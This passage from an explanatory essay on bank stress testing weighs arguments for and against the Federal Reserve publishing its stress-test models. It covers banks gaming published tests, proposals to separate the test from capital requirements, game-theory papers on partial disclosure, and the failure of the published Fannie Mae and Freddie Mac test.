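Guynn thinks the word "gaming" is too vague to justify secrecy. He asks whether drivers who average 74.9 miles an hour where the speed limit is 75 are gaming the limit or complying with it. Covas calls adapting to the Fed's standards "obedience and compliance". On this view, a bank that makes fewer of the loans the Fed considers risky is doing what the Fed wants.

The comparison works when a lower measurement comes with a lower risk. A driver who slows from 85 to 74.9 is safer, even if the only motive is to avoid a fine. But a speed camera measures speed directly, while the Fed has to estimate a bank's losses, and a bank can sometimes lower the estimate without lowering the losses.

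Suppose, as before, that Bank A moves $100 billion from corporate loans with a projected loss rate of 9% into a category with a projected rate of 4%. If the 9% is accurate, the benefit depends on how much the new loans would actually lose:

| Actual loss rate on the new loans | Change in projected losses | Change in actual losses |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $5 billion lower | $5 billion lower |
| 9% | $5 billion lower | No change |
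| 12% | $5 billion lower | $3 billion higher |

Bank A's required capital falls by the same amount in every row. If the new loans would actually lose 4%, Bank A has complied in Guynn's sense. If they would lose 12%, it has become riskier while being required to hold less capital. To make the bank safer, the change also has to last until a recession arrives, and the short-term hedges that Barr described would not have lasted that long.

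Guynn accepts that a bank might improve its result without reducing its risk, but he would deal with this through penalties instead of secrecy. The Fed could ban specific practices and punish banks that use them with fines or lower supervisory ratings. Covas suggests looking shortly before the test date for unusually large, temporary trades that customers' orders can't explain, and ignoring any benefit from them.

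These remedies work better for short-term hedges than for loans. A bank that lends more in a category the model treats leniently looks much like a bank responding to its customers. Covas himself considers it "entirely appropriate" for banks to make business decisions based on how the test treats an activity, so it is unclear what the Fed would punish.

Covas also argues that banks can't easily reshape their loans to suit a model, because lending depends on a bank's business and on demand. Yet he cites research by Bräuning and Fillat that found banks with poor results changed their portfolios to resemble those of banks with good results. The banks did this while most details of the models were still private.

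His preferred defence is to make the models more accurate, since a bank can't exploit an error that the Fed has corrected. Greater accuracy would help, but a bank could still exploit a model that is too lenient in just one category.

Guynn also expects little harm because, he argues, a sensible bank will follow whichever model is more cautious, its own or the Fed's. If the Fed's model projects larger losses on some kind of loan, the bank will make fewer of those loans because they require more capital, and if its own model projects larger losses, it will make fewer because it believes they are dangerous. On this reasoning, publication would push banks towards safe assets rather than risky ones.

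This works only if the bank trusts its own model more than the Fed's and acts on it. Guynn thought both very likely. But a risky loan with a low capital requirement can offer shareholders an attractive return, especially since creditors or taxpayers may bear part of the loss if the bank fails. Managers might make such loans even if the bank's risk officers advise against them.

Even Guynn accepts that the Fed should keep the test's market shock secret until after the date on which it records banks' trading positions, because the shock is meant to be unexpected.

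### What the Fed concedes about gaming

In 2024 Bowman said that publishing the models would not undermine the purpose of the test. In its October 2025 proposal, however, the Federal Reserve acknowledged that publication could help banks "more easily optimize their exposures" to reduce their capital requirements, and that risks could then build up where its models underestimate them. Banks might also have a stronger incentive to cut certain exposures temporarily before the test.

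The Fed also conceded that banks might rely more on its models and less on their own, or redesign their own to resemble the Fed's. This would weaken Guynn's argument, because a bank can't follow the more cautious of two models if both contain the same mistake. Many banks could then take on the same underestimated risk at once.

The requirement to take comments could make this worse by delaying a correction while banks expand where the model is too lenient. Guynn dismissed a similar worry in 2019. Critics of disclosure had pointed to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies whose regulator used a published test and failed to keep it up to date before the 2008 crisis. Guynn blamed the regulator's weakness and expected the Fed to act faster.

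The Fed concluded that the benefits of publication outweighed these drawbacks, but it did not estimate how much banks might reduce their required capital by gaming the test. Its main safeguards are the earlier balance sheet date and the wider range of days for the market shock. Neither prevents a bank from using the published models to choose which loans to make before next year's test.

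## The case for publishing results but keeping the test secret

Fed governor Michael Barr, who cast the only vote against the September 2026 rules, wants the Fed to publish each bank's results without revealing the test in advance. Daniel Tarullo, who, like Barr, once oversaw the Fed's bank supervision, takes a similar view. So do the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kim Schoenholtz, who argued in Money and Banking's *An Open Letter to Randal K. Quarles* (2020) that scenarios should be "transparent after the fact, not before".

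Cecchetti and Schoenholtz wrote that letter because they thought the Fed was publishing too little. In June 2020 the Fed planned to release only combined results from a special analysis of how Covid-19 might affect large banks. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz wanted figures for every bank, because creditors who can't tell weak banks from strong ones may pull their money from both. But they thought investors would learn little from a good result if the bank had been able to prepare for the exact test.

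### The exam comparison

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz's *Transparent stress tests?* (Money and Banking, 2016) compared the Fed's practice at the time to giving students past exams. Students learn what kind of question to expect and can complain afterwards if an exam was unfair. But a professor who let the class debate this year's questions beforehand couldn't tell which students knew the subject.

The comparison understates what an unfair test costs a bank, which may have to hold billions of dollars of extra capital for a year. Under the old system, the Fed rarely changed a result on appeal.

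The comparison works better as an answer to Guynn, who likened adapting to the stress test to obeying a speed limit. A speed limit covers every driver's speed on the road. Tarullo points out that a stress test covers only some of the bad conditions a bank might face, and the Fed wants banks to survive the others too.

Suppose Bank A's capital ratio would fall by 3 percentage points in either a property crash or a wave of corporate bankruptcies. The Fed announces that it will test for a property crash. Bank A swaps property loans for corporate loans, and its ratio would now fall by 2 points in the property crash and 4 points in the bankruptcies. Its required capital drops by $10 billion, although the bank is no safer overall.

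Real crises differ from one another at least this much. The 2008 crisis hit banks that traded mortgage securities hardest, while the Covid-19 shutdown did more harm to ordinary lenders. Tarullo notes that the Fed had never included a pandemic in a severe scenario before 2020.

These critics disagree about how much the Fed should have revealed under the old system. Barr thinks the model descriptions the Fed published from 2019 struck the right balance. Tarullo suspects that those descriptions let banks reconstruct most of the model. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz wanted the Fed to reveal less than it did in 2016, by choosing the balance sheet date at random so that banks couldn't make their accounts look better for it. The Fed already does something similar for the market shock.

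### Lending on the right side of a line

Barr made ten objections when the Fed proposed to make its models and scenarios public in October 2025. One was that banks would move into risky assets where the Fed's model projects smaller losses than their own models do. Guynn had predicted the opposite, that a sensible bank would follow whichever model was more cautious.

Tarullo uses credit scores to show how a bank could game a published model. Suppose the Fed's model projects losses of 12% on credit card lending to people who score below 630, and 6% on lending to everyone else. The actual risk changes gradually, so a bank would lose 10% on people who score 625 and 9.6% on people who score 635. If it moves $10 billion of lending from the first group to the second, its projected losses fall by $600 million and its actual losses by $40 million. It could also coach its customers to raise their scores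 just enough to reach 630.

The model becomes less accurate as banks do this. Its 6% was an average for everyone who scored 630 or more, most of whom were much safer than people who scored 635. Once banks concentrate their lending just above 630, the true average is higher, but the model still projects 6% until the Fed updates it.

Tarullo thinks the equations would be less useful to banks if the Fed used several scenarios, or changed its single scenario a lot from year to year. Either change would make it harder for a bank to prepare for one particular fall in house prices, but would do less about the credit score line, which lowers projected losses in almost any recession. Barr also complains that the Fed's new rules for writing scenarios make the scenarios easier to predict and leave less room for unusual risks.

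Barr also expects banks to keep less spare capital. Bank A has $120 billion of capital and a requirement of $81 billion, and it keeps part of the $39 billion difference in case the next test goes badly. If it can calculate its next result, it can pay some of that money to shareholders. Covas considers this reduction a benefit because he thinks the extra capital holds back lending, but Barr wants banks to have it when a real recession arrives.

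### Comments that push requirements down

Barr warns that public comment could become a "one-way ratchet", because banks will object only to errors that raise their capital requirements.

This could weaken the test even if every objection is correct. Suppose the Fed's models overestimate Bank A's losses on four kinds of loan and underestimate them on four others, each time by $1 billion, or 0.1% of its risk-weighted assets. The errors cancel out. Banks then report only the four overestimates, with good evidence, and the Fed corrects them. The models now contain half as many errors, but they understate Bank A's total losses by $4 billion.

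Some apparent overestimates may also be deliberate. Barr says the Fed makes cautious assumptions partly because its models leave out contagion, the extra losses that banks suffer when several large banks are in trouble at once. If the Fed replaces each cautious assumption with its best guess, the test will no longer allow for those losses.

Tarullo expects the threat of lawsuits to add to the pressure. The Fed has to answer every significant comment, and it might soften a scenario to lower the risk of losing in court. He cites a 2018 blog post by an employee of a bank trade group, who suggested that the Fed would need to explain why it had assumed a 65% fall in share prices rather than 50% or 70%. The Fed can show that such a number is plausible, but not that it is the right one for a hypothetical recession.

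Tarullo accepts that publishing the models' code would bring useful comments from independent economists, but he suspects that the banks' comments would overwhelm theirs, because banks have more money and more at stake.

The Fed's decisions so far haven't all made the test easier. It softened some price moves in the 2026 scenarios after taking comments, but it also adopted a second market shock, which can only make the test harsher.

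### The $115 billion estimate

Barr argues that the Fed's October 2025 proposal started lowering requirements before any comments had arrived, because it also changed the models. He said the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by roughly one percentage point. That comes to about $115 billion of capital across all the banks. The new mortgage model, for example, leaves out regional differences in losses, and the new operational risk model projects the same losses however severe the recession is.

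The Fed answered that changes to its income model would largely offset this. It estimated that the whole package would cause a 0.29-point rise, which is about $33 billion if one point is worth $115 billion. The income model and the other changes would therefore have to cancel out about 0.7 points.

Barr doubts that the offset will last. The new income model relies on the banking industry's own estimates of noninterest income and expenses, so banks have a reason to make those estimates more optimistic. If they do, projected income will rise and the offset will shrink. The Fed has already asked for comments on a new way for the model to project noninterest income.

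The $115 billion is weak evidence against publication itself. The Fed could have published its old models unchanged, or made the same changes in private. Tarullo describes how the Fed made the test milder and more predictable between 2018 and 2021, when its equations were still secret. It varied the scenario less from year to year and abandoned a plan to model some of the knock-on effects of a crisis. Under the new rules, outsiders can at least learn of a material change in advance and object to it.

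The stress test also determines only part of a bank's capital requirement. Barr (2026) warned in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* that the Fed's separate proposals to revise its capital rules, together with the stress test changes, would lower the common equity that banks must hold.

### Models that are slow to change

Banks keep inventing new products, and the Fed has to adjust its models to keep up. Barr fears that public comment will make these updates too slow. He writes in *Statement on Stress Test Proposal by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2025) that this happened to the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which never updated its published models. Tarullo estimates that notice and comment takes at least six months for any rule that attracts significant comment. Barr also doubts that the Fed has enough staff to publish its models and scenarios, answer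 the comments and run the test on time every year.

By February 2026, Barr thought the problem had already begun. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), he objected that the freeze on buffers left banks with outdated requirements when the Fed could have used the 2026 results. But the freeze covers the move to a new system, so it doesn't show how quickly the Fed will update its models once that system is running.

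Secrecy also did not keep the old test up to date. In 2016 the Fed planned to add to its models the losses from fire sales, in which many banks have to sell the same assets quickly. It never did, although its staff later published a paper on how to model a related problem, the loss of funding in a crisis.

Tarullo gives the Covid-19 pandemic as another example. In March 2020 the economy became worse than in the scenario the Fed had published a few weeks earlier. The Fed's rules allowed it to restart the test with a new scenario, but it continued with the old one until June. Randal Quarles, then its vice chair for supervision, said there was no time to restart and still meet the usual deadline. The Fed ran a full test with an updated scenario later that year, but did not use it to set capital requirements.

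Tarullo blames institutional habit as well as pressure from banks. Public comment would add another delay in an emergency, when the Fed needs to find out quickly which banks are short of capital.

### Banks that copy the Fed

Barr also worries about a "model monoculture", in which banks imitate the Fed's model instead of investing in their own. Ben Bernanke used the phrase in 2013 as Fed chair, according to the Risk.net article *DFAST monoculture is its own test*.

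A bank needs its own model because the Fed's scenario may miss whatever would hurt that bank most. During the 2009 test, supervisors found that many of the largest US banks needed days to work out how much they could lose if one important trading partner failed. In the following years, the Fed reviewed how well banks planned their capital, and it could block dividends at a bank that planned badly. Tarullo says this threat, which the Fed has since given up, pushed senior managers to fix problems that supervisors had complained about for years.

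The Risk.net article quotes William Dudley, who as president of the New York Fed in 2011 compared fully explaining a test to showing a child how to solve every homework problem. A parent who does this never finds out whether the child can do the work alone.

Even before the Fed released its equations, banks had less reason than they once did to maintain their own models. Every bank with more than $10 billion of assets used to have to run its own version of the test. Since reforms in 2019, only the eight most important US banks have had to do so every year. Some others do it every two years, and banks with less than $250 billion of assets are exempt.

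The test was also fairly predictable while the equations were secret. *DFAST monoculture is its own test* cites a 2017 paper from the Office of Financial Research, a US government agency, that compared banks' loan losses in the two recession scenarios the Fed then used. Losses in the milder one predicted losses in the harsher one almost perfectly. The 2017 paper raised the concern that banks would prepare for such a routine test and neglect risks that are harder to spot.

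None of this shows that publishing the equations makes banks neglect their own models. The article acknowledges that it may not, and that outsiders would struggle to tell whether it does. If the Fed is worried, it could again require more banks to run their own tests, and it could do so without keeping its own models secret.

Copying the Fed's model could also lead many banks into the same assets. If one bank misjudges a type of loan, it can sell those loans to banks that avoided them, but if twenty banks make the same mistake because they all followed the Fed's model, they will all want to sell at once. Money and Banking makes a similar point that when a large shock hits every bank, a bank has nobody to sell to. The Fed's models leave out the extra losses from many banks selling at once, so the results would not show the danger building up.

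### Disclosure cannot be undone

Barr thinks the Fed should have asked for comments on whether to publish its equations before releasing them. If later comments persuaded the Fed that publication was a mistake, it could not take the equations back.

Covas's argument about delaying loans applies here too. A regulator unsure whether publication will do more harm than good has a reason to wait, since it can publish later. But while it waits, any errors that outsiders would have found stay in the models.

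If publishing the equations proves to be a mistake, the harm could last until the Fed replaces them. The new rules also require the Fed to publish any material replacement, so a future board that wanted a secret test would have to repeal that requirement and then rebuild the models.

### Separating the test from capital requirements

Barr would stop using the test to set capital, which would also remove the banks' legal claim to comment on it. The Fed could then withdraw the new process.

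An ordinary regulation would set each bank's buffer. Barr thinks the current 2.5% minimum is probably right for most large banks outside the eight most important ones. Banks with large trading businesses would need more, because their test results have usually given them higher buffers. He would add most of the difference through a requirement linked to the risk of their trading positions, so that total capital did not fall.

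The Fed would keep testing the banks and publishing each one's results. It could run several scenarios a year and change its models whenever it saw a new risk. When Barr was vice chair for supervision, the Fed tried extra scenarios that did not affect capital, including one with high inflation in a weak economy and one in which large trading partners outside the banking system failed. If the results showed for several years that the fixed buffers were too low or too high, the Fed could change them through notice and comment.

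Barr admits that this would make capital requirements less tailored to each bank. Suppose the test would give Bank A a buffer of 3.6% and a riskier bank of the same size a buffer of 6.4%. A fixed buffer of 5% for both would keep their total required capital the same, but Bank A would need $14 billion more and the riskier bank $14 billion less.

Little would change for many banks. By Tarullo's count, 15 of the 34 banks tested in 2023 had the minimum buffer of 2.5%, another 7 had buffers of up to 4%, and 12 had higher ones. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had buffers above 4% every year from 2020 to 2023, so a higher requirement for trading banks would restore some of the tailoring. In exceptional cases, Barr would have the Fed order an individual bank to hold more capital, as UK regulators can.

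Sarah Flowers, head of capital advocacy at the Bank Policy Institute, told Banking Dive that the plan was poor policy and inconsistent with the law and with the Fed's commitments to the public and a federal court. She has a point about the commitments, since the banks had agreed to pause their lawsuit while the Fed carried out its promise to publish. Her legal objection is harder to follow, because the Dodd-Frank Act requires the Fed to run the test and publish a summary of the results but, as Tarullo notes, doesn't specify what the Fed must do when a bank has too little capital.

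### Tarullo's reluctant choice

Tarullo ran bank supervision at the Fed when it first tied the test to capital in 2012, and in principle he would still keep the link. His ideal test would set capital using several scenarios that change every year and models that the Fed updates regularly. But by 2024 he had concluded that the Fed couldn't sustain such a test against pressure from banks, its own habits and changes of leadership. The remaining realistic options were to keep the existing test or separate it from capital.

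Tarullo leaned towards separating stress tests from capital requirements, for some of the same reasons as Barr. He added that capital requirements would then depend less on which party holds the White House. A new board can soften a stress test without changing any regulation, but it would have to propose a lower fixed buffer in public.

He is more worried than Barr about what the Fed would lose. Senior managers pay attention to the test because it affects how much money their bank can return to shareholders. Without that link, both the banks and the Fed would probably assign fewer good people to the test, and an emergency test might go less well. Barr objects to a predictable test partly because banks would neglect their own risk management, but Barr's alternative could lead them to do the same.

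Banks could also game the fixed requirements, since the risk weights behind them are public and rarely change. Tarullo expects more gaming after a separation, though he can't say how much more. He would therefore raise the fixed buffers, and would firmly oppose a separation that left them unchanged.

Publishing the results could also be awkward for the Fed. Suppose a bank has a fixed buffer of 4%, and the Fed reports that the bank's capital ratio would fall by 6 percentage points in one of five scenarios. Members of Congress and journalists would ask why the Fed was not making the bank raise capital. The Fed could answer that no single scenario should decide a bank's requirement, but Tarullo still expects some confusion about what the test is for. If the Fed published only combined results to avoid this, investors would lose the figures for individual banks that Cecchetti and Schoenholtz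 consider essential.

Tarullo wrote in 2024 that the case for separating the stress test from capital requirements would become much stronger if the Fed, to avoid any risk of losing in court, gave banks advance notice of scenarios and model changes. The Fed has now adopted that process. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the advocacy group Better Markets, responded to the final rules by calling for separation. He described the test as an increasingly hollow way to set capital and wants supervisors to use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

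## The case for revealing part of the test

A regulator can publish part of its supervisory model. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) uses game theory to work out how much the regulator should tell banks before a test, and finds that revealing part of the model is sometimes best. This is less favourable to openness than the common view that more disclosure is better up to a point. If the regulator can also choose how hard the test is, revealing nothing is sometimes best, and even when revealing part of the model helps, banks still exploit some of what they learn.

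### One bank and one regulator

In a working paper, Leitner and Williams (2020) describe a game between a bank and a regulator. The bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one, and it knows exactly what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis. The regulator has only its supervisory model's estimate, which tends to be higher for better assets but can be wrong.

The bank wants the risky asset however badly it would do in a crisis, but society benefits only if the asset would still be worth enough in one. Suppose the safe asset always pays $1, while the risky one pays $2 in normal times and 20 cents in a crisis, which has a 10% chance of happening. The risky asset pays $1.82 on average, 82 cents more than the safe one, so the bank prefers it. But a bank left with 20 cents may default on its debts or stop lending. If that would cost other people more than $8.20, the average harm is greater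 than the bank's 82-cent gain, and society would be better off with the safe asset.

The game has five steps:

1. The regulator announces the pass mark and how much it will reveal about its model's estimate.
2. The bank learns the risky asset's true crisis value, and the regulator learns the estimate.
3. The regulator reveals what it promised to reveal.
4. The bank picks an asset.
5. The regulator runs the test. The safe asset always passes, and the risky asset passes if the estimate reaches the pass mark. A bank that fails has to switch to the safe asset and also bears a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

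The bank therefore picks the risky asset only if:

*chance of passing × gain from the risky asset ≥ chance of failing × cost of failing*

Large US banks no longer pass or fail in this way. The closest equivalent to failing is a capital requirement higher than the bank had planned for.

### Gaming and underinvestment

An invented example shows the benefits and drawbacks of secrecy. A bank comes across 300 risky assets, one at a time. A third are bad for society, a third fair and a third good. The regulator's model rates each asset low, medium or high, but makes some mistakes.

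| Asset | Value to society if the bank holds it | Rated low | Rated medium | Rated high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bad | −$6 million each | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 100 fair | $6 million each | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 100 good | $12 million each | 10 | 30 | 60 |

The bank gains $10 million from any risky asset that passes and loses $10 million from any that fails, so it invests only if the chance of passing is at least 50%. The regulator can set a hard test, which only assets with high ratings pass, or an easy one, which assets with medium ratings pass too.

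| Test | Ratings | Assets the bank ends up holding | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Revealed | 10 bad, 30 fair, 60 good | $840 million |
| Hard | Secret | 60 good | $720 million |
| Easy | Revealed | 40 bad, 70 fair, 90 good | $1,260 million |
| Easy | Secret | 70 fair, 90 good | $1,500 million |

When the regulator reveals the ratings, the bank games the test by buying every asset that will pass, including bad ones that the model has overrated. Under a secret hard test, the bank avoids bad assets, but it also avoids all the fair ones, because they have only a 30% chance of passing. Leitner and Williams call this underinvestment. In the example, society loses more from underinvestment than from gaming, so if the regulator must use the hard test, it should reveal the ratings.

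Making the test easier fixes the underinvestment. A fair asset now has a 70% chance of passing, so the bank buys it, while a bad asset has a 40% chance and still isn't worth the risk. Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy is always better if the regulator can set the pass mark freely and must reveal everything or nothing. Revealing the test can be better only when secrecy makes the bank too cautious, and the regulator can then lower the pass mark just enough to correct this.

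This supports the critics of publication only if the Fed is willing to ease a secret test that deters banks from sound lending. Leitner and Williams cite some evidence that uncertainty has this effect. A 2016 study by Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino suggests that banks cut mortgage lending while they were unsure how regulators would define a "qualified mortgage". That uncertainty was about a regulation, though, not a stress test.

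A secret test also requires the regulator to fail some assets it has good reason to think are sound. Under the secret easy test, the bank buys only fair and good assets, yet 40 of them fail because the model underrates them. The regulator would be tempted to pass them, but the bank avoids bad assets only because it expects assets with low ratings to fail. Leitner and Williams show that secrecy is still better than full disclosure when the regulator can't commit to a pass mark in advance.

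### When a green light helps

Now suppose the bank has a greater appetite for risk and gains $18 million from each risky asset that passes. It will invest if the chance of passing is at least 36%. Bad assets have a 40% chance of passing the secret easy test, so the bank buys everything. Society gets $1,260 million, no more than if the regulator had revealed the ratings.

The regulator could make the secret test slightly harder by failing one in seven of the medium-rated assets at random. That lowers a bad asset's chance of passing to about 36%, just enough to deter the bank. But some fair and good assets also fail, and society gets $1,414 million.

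Alternatively, the regulator could keep the easy test and tell the bank only whether an asset has a high rating. Under this cutoff disclosure rule, the regulator picks a score in advance and reveals whether the model's estimate is above or below it. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a summary by Leitner and Williams, compares news of a high rating to a green light.

With a green light, the bank is certain to pass and buys the asset even if it is bad. Without one, it knows that the rating is low or medium. Only 30 of the 90 bad assets without a green light (33%) would pass, so the bank doesn't buy them. It still buys fair assets, which have a 57% chance of passing, and good ones, which have a 75% chance. The bank ends up with 10 bad assets instead of 40, and society gets $1,440 million.

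That beats the slightly harder secret test by only $26 million, and which option is better depends on how much harm a bad asset does. If each bad asset cost society $12 million instead of $6 million, the green light would be worth $1,380 million, less than the harder secret test, which would still be worth $1,414 million because it keeps every bad asset out. This is why Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure can be best when banks have a high appetite for risk or when capital shortfalls are not very costly.

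Tarullo warned in 2017 that if the Fed published its models, it would have to raise minimum capital requirements materially. Leitner and Williams think this is only partly right. With this risk-hungry bank, a regulator does best to pass every medium-rated asset if it reveals the ratings, and to fail some of them if it keeps the ratings secret, so the secret test is stricter.

### Why the best rule can have a peak

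A cutoff rule is the best the regulator can do if each message covers an unbroken range of scores. It can sometimes do better by using one message for both very high and very low scores. Suppose the model scores assets from 1 to 10 and the pass mark is 6:

| Model's score | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5 | 6 | 7–8 | 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | A | B | C | C | B | A |
| How good an asset must be for the bank to buy it | Fairly good | Good | Very good | Very good | Good | Fairly good |

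The bottom row rises until the pass mark and then falls, which is what Leitner and Williams mean by "single-peaked". A bank that receives message A learns that the score is either excellent or terrible. A bank with a good asset can be fairly sure that the score is excellent, but a bank with a bad asset has to worry that it is terrible. In the earlier example, if the regulator also gave a green light to 30% of the low-rated assets, a good asset with a green light would still pass 95% of the time, but a bad one would pass only 36%.

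However, those low-rated assets would no longer help deter the bank from buying a bad asset when it gets no green light. A bad asset without the green light would have a 42% chance of passing, and the bank would buy it, so the mixture isn't worth using in that example. It would also be hard to use in practice, because a bank can work out whether its score is excellent or terrible if the regulator publishes its equations.

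### The assumptions behind the result

The case for secrecy depends most on the regulator's freedom to choose a pass mark that suits the bank. Suppose two banks have the same 300 assets and face the same easy test. The first doesn't mind failing and buys everything, while the second is so afraid of failing that it invests only when it is certain to pass. If the regulator keeps the ratings secret, society gets $1,260 million from the first bank and nothing from the second, whereas revealing them yields $1,260 million from each. No single secret test suits both banks, because one easy enough for the second would let the first keep nearly every bad asset. A main conclusion of the first version of Leitner and Williams's paper (2017) was that secrecy is a mistake if the regulator is too unsure about how banks differ.

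This matters for the Fed because it applies the same models and buffer formula to credit card lenders, trading firms and the US subsidiaries of foreign banks.

The case for partial disclosure also assumes that the regulator will keep its promise about what to reveal. Once the regulator has seen a high rating, it would rather withhold the green light so that the bank stays cautious. If banks expect this, they learn nothing when the green light is withheld. Leitner and Williams think regulators can make such a promise credible in a test they repeat every year.

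If the regulator could penalize failure as heavily as it liked, it would hardly need disclosure. It could keep the model secret, threaten an enormous penalty and pass almost every bank, and banks would still avoid bad assets. Guynn also wanted penalties, but as a substitute for secrecy, whereas in this theory they work best alongside it.

Leitner and Williams acknowledge that their game is played only once, with a single risky asset and a single estimate. Real banks take the test repeatedly and can learn about a secret model from their past results, so secrecy probably protects less than the theory assumes. Real banks can also choose among many loans. Leitner and Williams warn that even the Fed's 2019 practice of publishing loss rates for hypothetical portfolios could draw too many banks into those portfolios, because banks would know how the Fed treats them.

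The theory also doesn't let banks decide how much to spend on their own risk models. In a simple extension, they would pay for one only if the regulator's model were secret, which supports Barr's worry about banks copying the Fed. But Leitner and Williams point out that secrecy could lead banks to spend the money on predicting the test instead of measuring risk.

The biggest omission for the US debate is that publishing a model can improve it. Suppose public comments halved the model's mistakes in the original example, where the bank gains $10 million from each asset that passes. The easy test would then pass 20 bad assets instead of 40, and fail 15 fair and 5 good ones instead of 30 and 10. Revealing the ratings would be worth $1,530 million, compared with $1,500 million for keeping the uncorrected model secret. But if banks reported only the mistakes that hurt them, as in Barr's "one-way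 ratchet", the model would still pass 40 bad assets, and revealing the ratings would be worth $1,410 million, less than keeping the model secret.

### What banks tell the regulator

Leitner and Williams assume that the regulator can see which asset a bank has chosen. In practice, the regulator relies partly on the bank's own reports, and the bank may use them to make a weak asset look strong. Zhao (2023), in *Regulatory Model Secrecy and Bank Reporting Discretion*, asks how disclosure affects such manipulation.

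In Zhao's game, the bank already holds an asset that is either sound or weak. The regulator uses a model to estimate how bad economic conditions would be under the scenario, and may share that estimate before the bank reports on its asset. The bank can pay to make a weak asset look more like a sound one in its report. The regulator then passes the bank if the report is good enough, given the expected conditions.

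The temptation to manipulate depends on how much the bank gains if a weak asset passes and on how much manipulation raises its chance of passing. These pull in opposite directions. As conditions improve, a weak asset becomes more valuable to keep, but the regulator also becomes more lenient, so manipulation makes less difference. These invented figures show the pattern:

| Conditions | Bank's gain if a weak asset passes | Rise in its chance of passing | Temptation (gain × rise) | Loss to society if it passes |
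|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | $1 million | 50 points | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| Bad | $4 million | 40 points | $1.6 million | $2 million |
| Mild | $5 million | 10 points | $0.5 million | $1 million |

If the three conditions are equally likely and the bank doesn't know which one holds, its temptation to manipulate is the average of the three, about $0.9 million. Revealing when conditions are very bad lowers the temptation to $0.5 million when manipulation does the most damage. But revealing when conditions are bad would raise it to $1.6 million, so the regulator should not distinguish bad conditions from mild ones. If manipulation rises in proportion to temptation and the regulator's leniency stays as in the table, this policy causes about a quarter less harm than complete secrecy and 15% less than full disclosure.

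Zhao finds that the best policy in general is to reveal estimates below some cutoff and withhold the rest. The regulator again has to commit to this in advance. Otherwise it will reveal each estimate whenever doing so would reduce manipulation at that moment, and it will end up revealing all of them, which leaves it worse off. Full disclosure can still be best if banks respond by improving their assets instead of only their reports.

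Zhao's theory probably matters more for Europe, where banks make most of the projections themselves, than for the US, where the Fed runs the models. It may matter most for tests of climate risk, which cover 30 to 50 years and leave banks a lot of discretion over what they report.

### What a regulator would have to measure

To use Leitner and Williams's theory, the Fed would need to know how much banks gain from risky assets relative to how much they lose from a bad result, and how widely that ratio varies between banks. A bank's spare capital is some evidence of its ratio, because a bank that fears a bad result will tend to keep more. But banks also hold spare capital for other reasons.

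The Fed would also need to estimate the harm that a bank's capital shortfall does to everyone else, which determines how much gaming the Fed can tolerate. This harm is hard to estimate because serious banking crises are rare and differ from one another.

Finally, the regulator would have to know how accurate its model is in a severe recession, and even then it may not be obvious whether to reveal the model. In one of Leitner and Williams's calculations, with a fixed pass mark, they made the model less accurate by mixing in random noise. Secrecy was best when noise made up between 7% and 66% of the mixture, and revealing the model was best below or above that range. If the model is accurate, the regulator has little need for the bank's own knowledge and can reveal which assets will pass. When the model is very noisy, passing is largely a matter of luck, and a bank that can't see its rating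 avoids risky assets altogether.

A regulator applying Zhao's theory would also have to measure how easily banks can distort their reports. It could compare what banks reported about their loans with the losses that followed, although honest mistakes and manipulation can look the same.

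## Whether banks game tests they know in advance

US banks have had the Fed's equations only since October 2025, so nobody yet knows how they will use them. The closest precedent is a test that another US regulator ran on two mortgage companies before the 2008 crisis, with all its equations public. The test failed badly, and critics of the Fed's new rules often cite it.

### The published test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

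Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy or guarantee mortgages that other lenders have made. In mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of US home loans. A 1992 law created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to base part of the two companies' capital requirement on a stress test. OFHEO had to open the test to public comment, make it public and describe it precisely enough for anyone with the data to run it. It therefore published every scenario, equation and coefficient.

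The test took almost a decade to write and came into force in 2002. Each quarter, OFHEO projected ten years of losses in a weak housing market, and the companies had to hold enough capital to survive them, plus 30% for management and operational risks. In a 2002 paper that Fannie Mae published, Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that a company meeting this standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported more than enough capital in all 24 quarters in which the test applied. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the US Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into them.

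In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated its model on loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. By 2008, 2.5% of the companies' mortgages were defaulting within two years, while the model predicted about 0.5%, even when given the path that house prices actually took.

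The scenario was mild too. OFHEO copied the path of house prices in a group of south-central states from 1984 to 1993, where prices rose slightly for ten quarters before falling 11% from their peak. In the actual crash, national prices fell almost 18%, starting at once. The early rise made the scenario milder because mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years.

Frame and colleagues then asked what a better model would have shown, using OFHEO's own house price path. They compared the capital the companies would have needed for these mortgages with the 0.45% that the law already required for mortgage guarantees:

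| Model | When required capital first passed 0.45% | Required capital when the government took over |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables such as local unemployment | Second quarter of 2007 | 3.7% |

With the best model and the actual path of house prices, the warning would have come in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the companies failed.

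### How much of the failure came from publication

Publication made the model harder to update. Because OFHEO had written every coefficient into a regulation, it had to go through notice and comment again to change one. The companies could also have worked out exactly how much extra capital a proposed change would require. OFHEO could still amend the rule, though, and issued technical amendments in December 2006.

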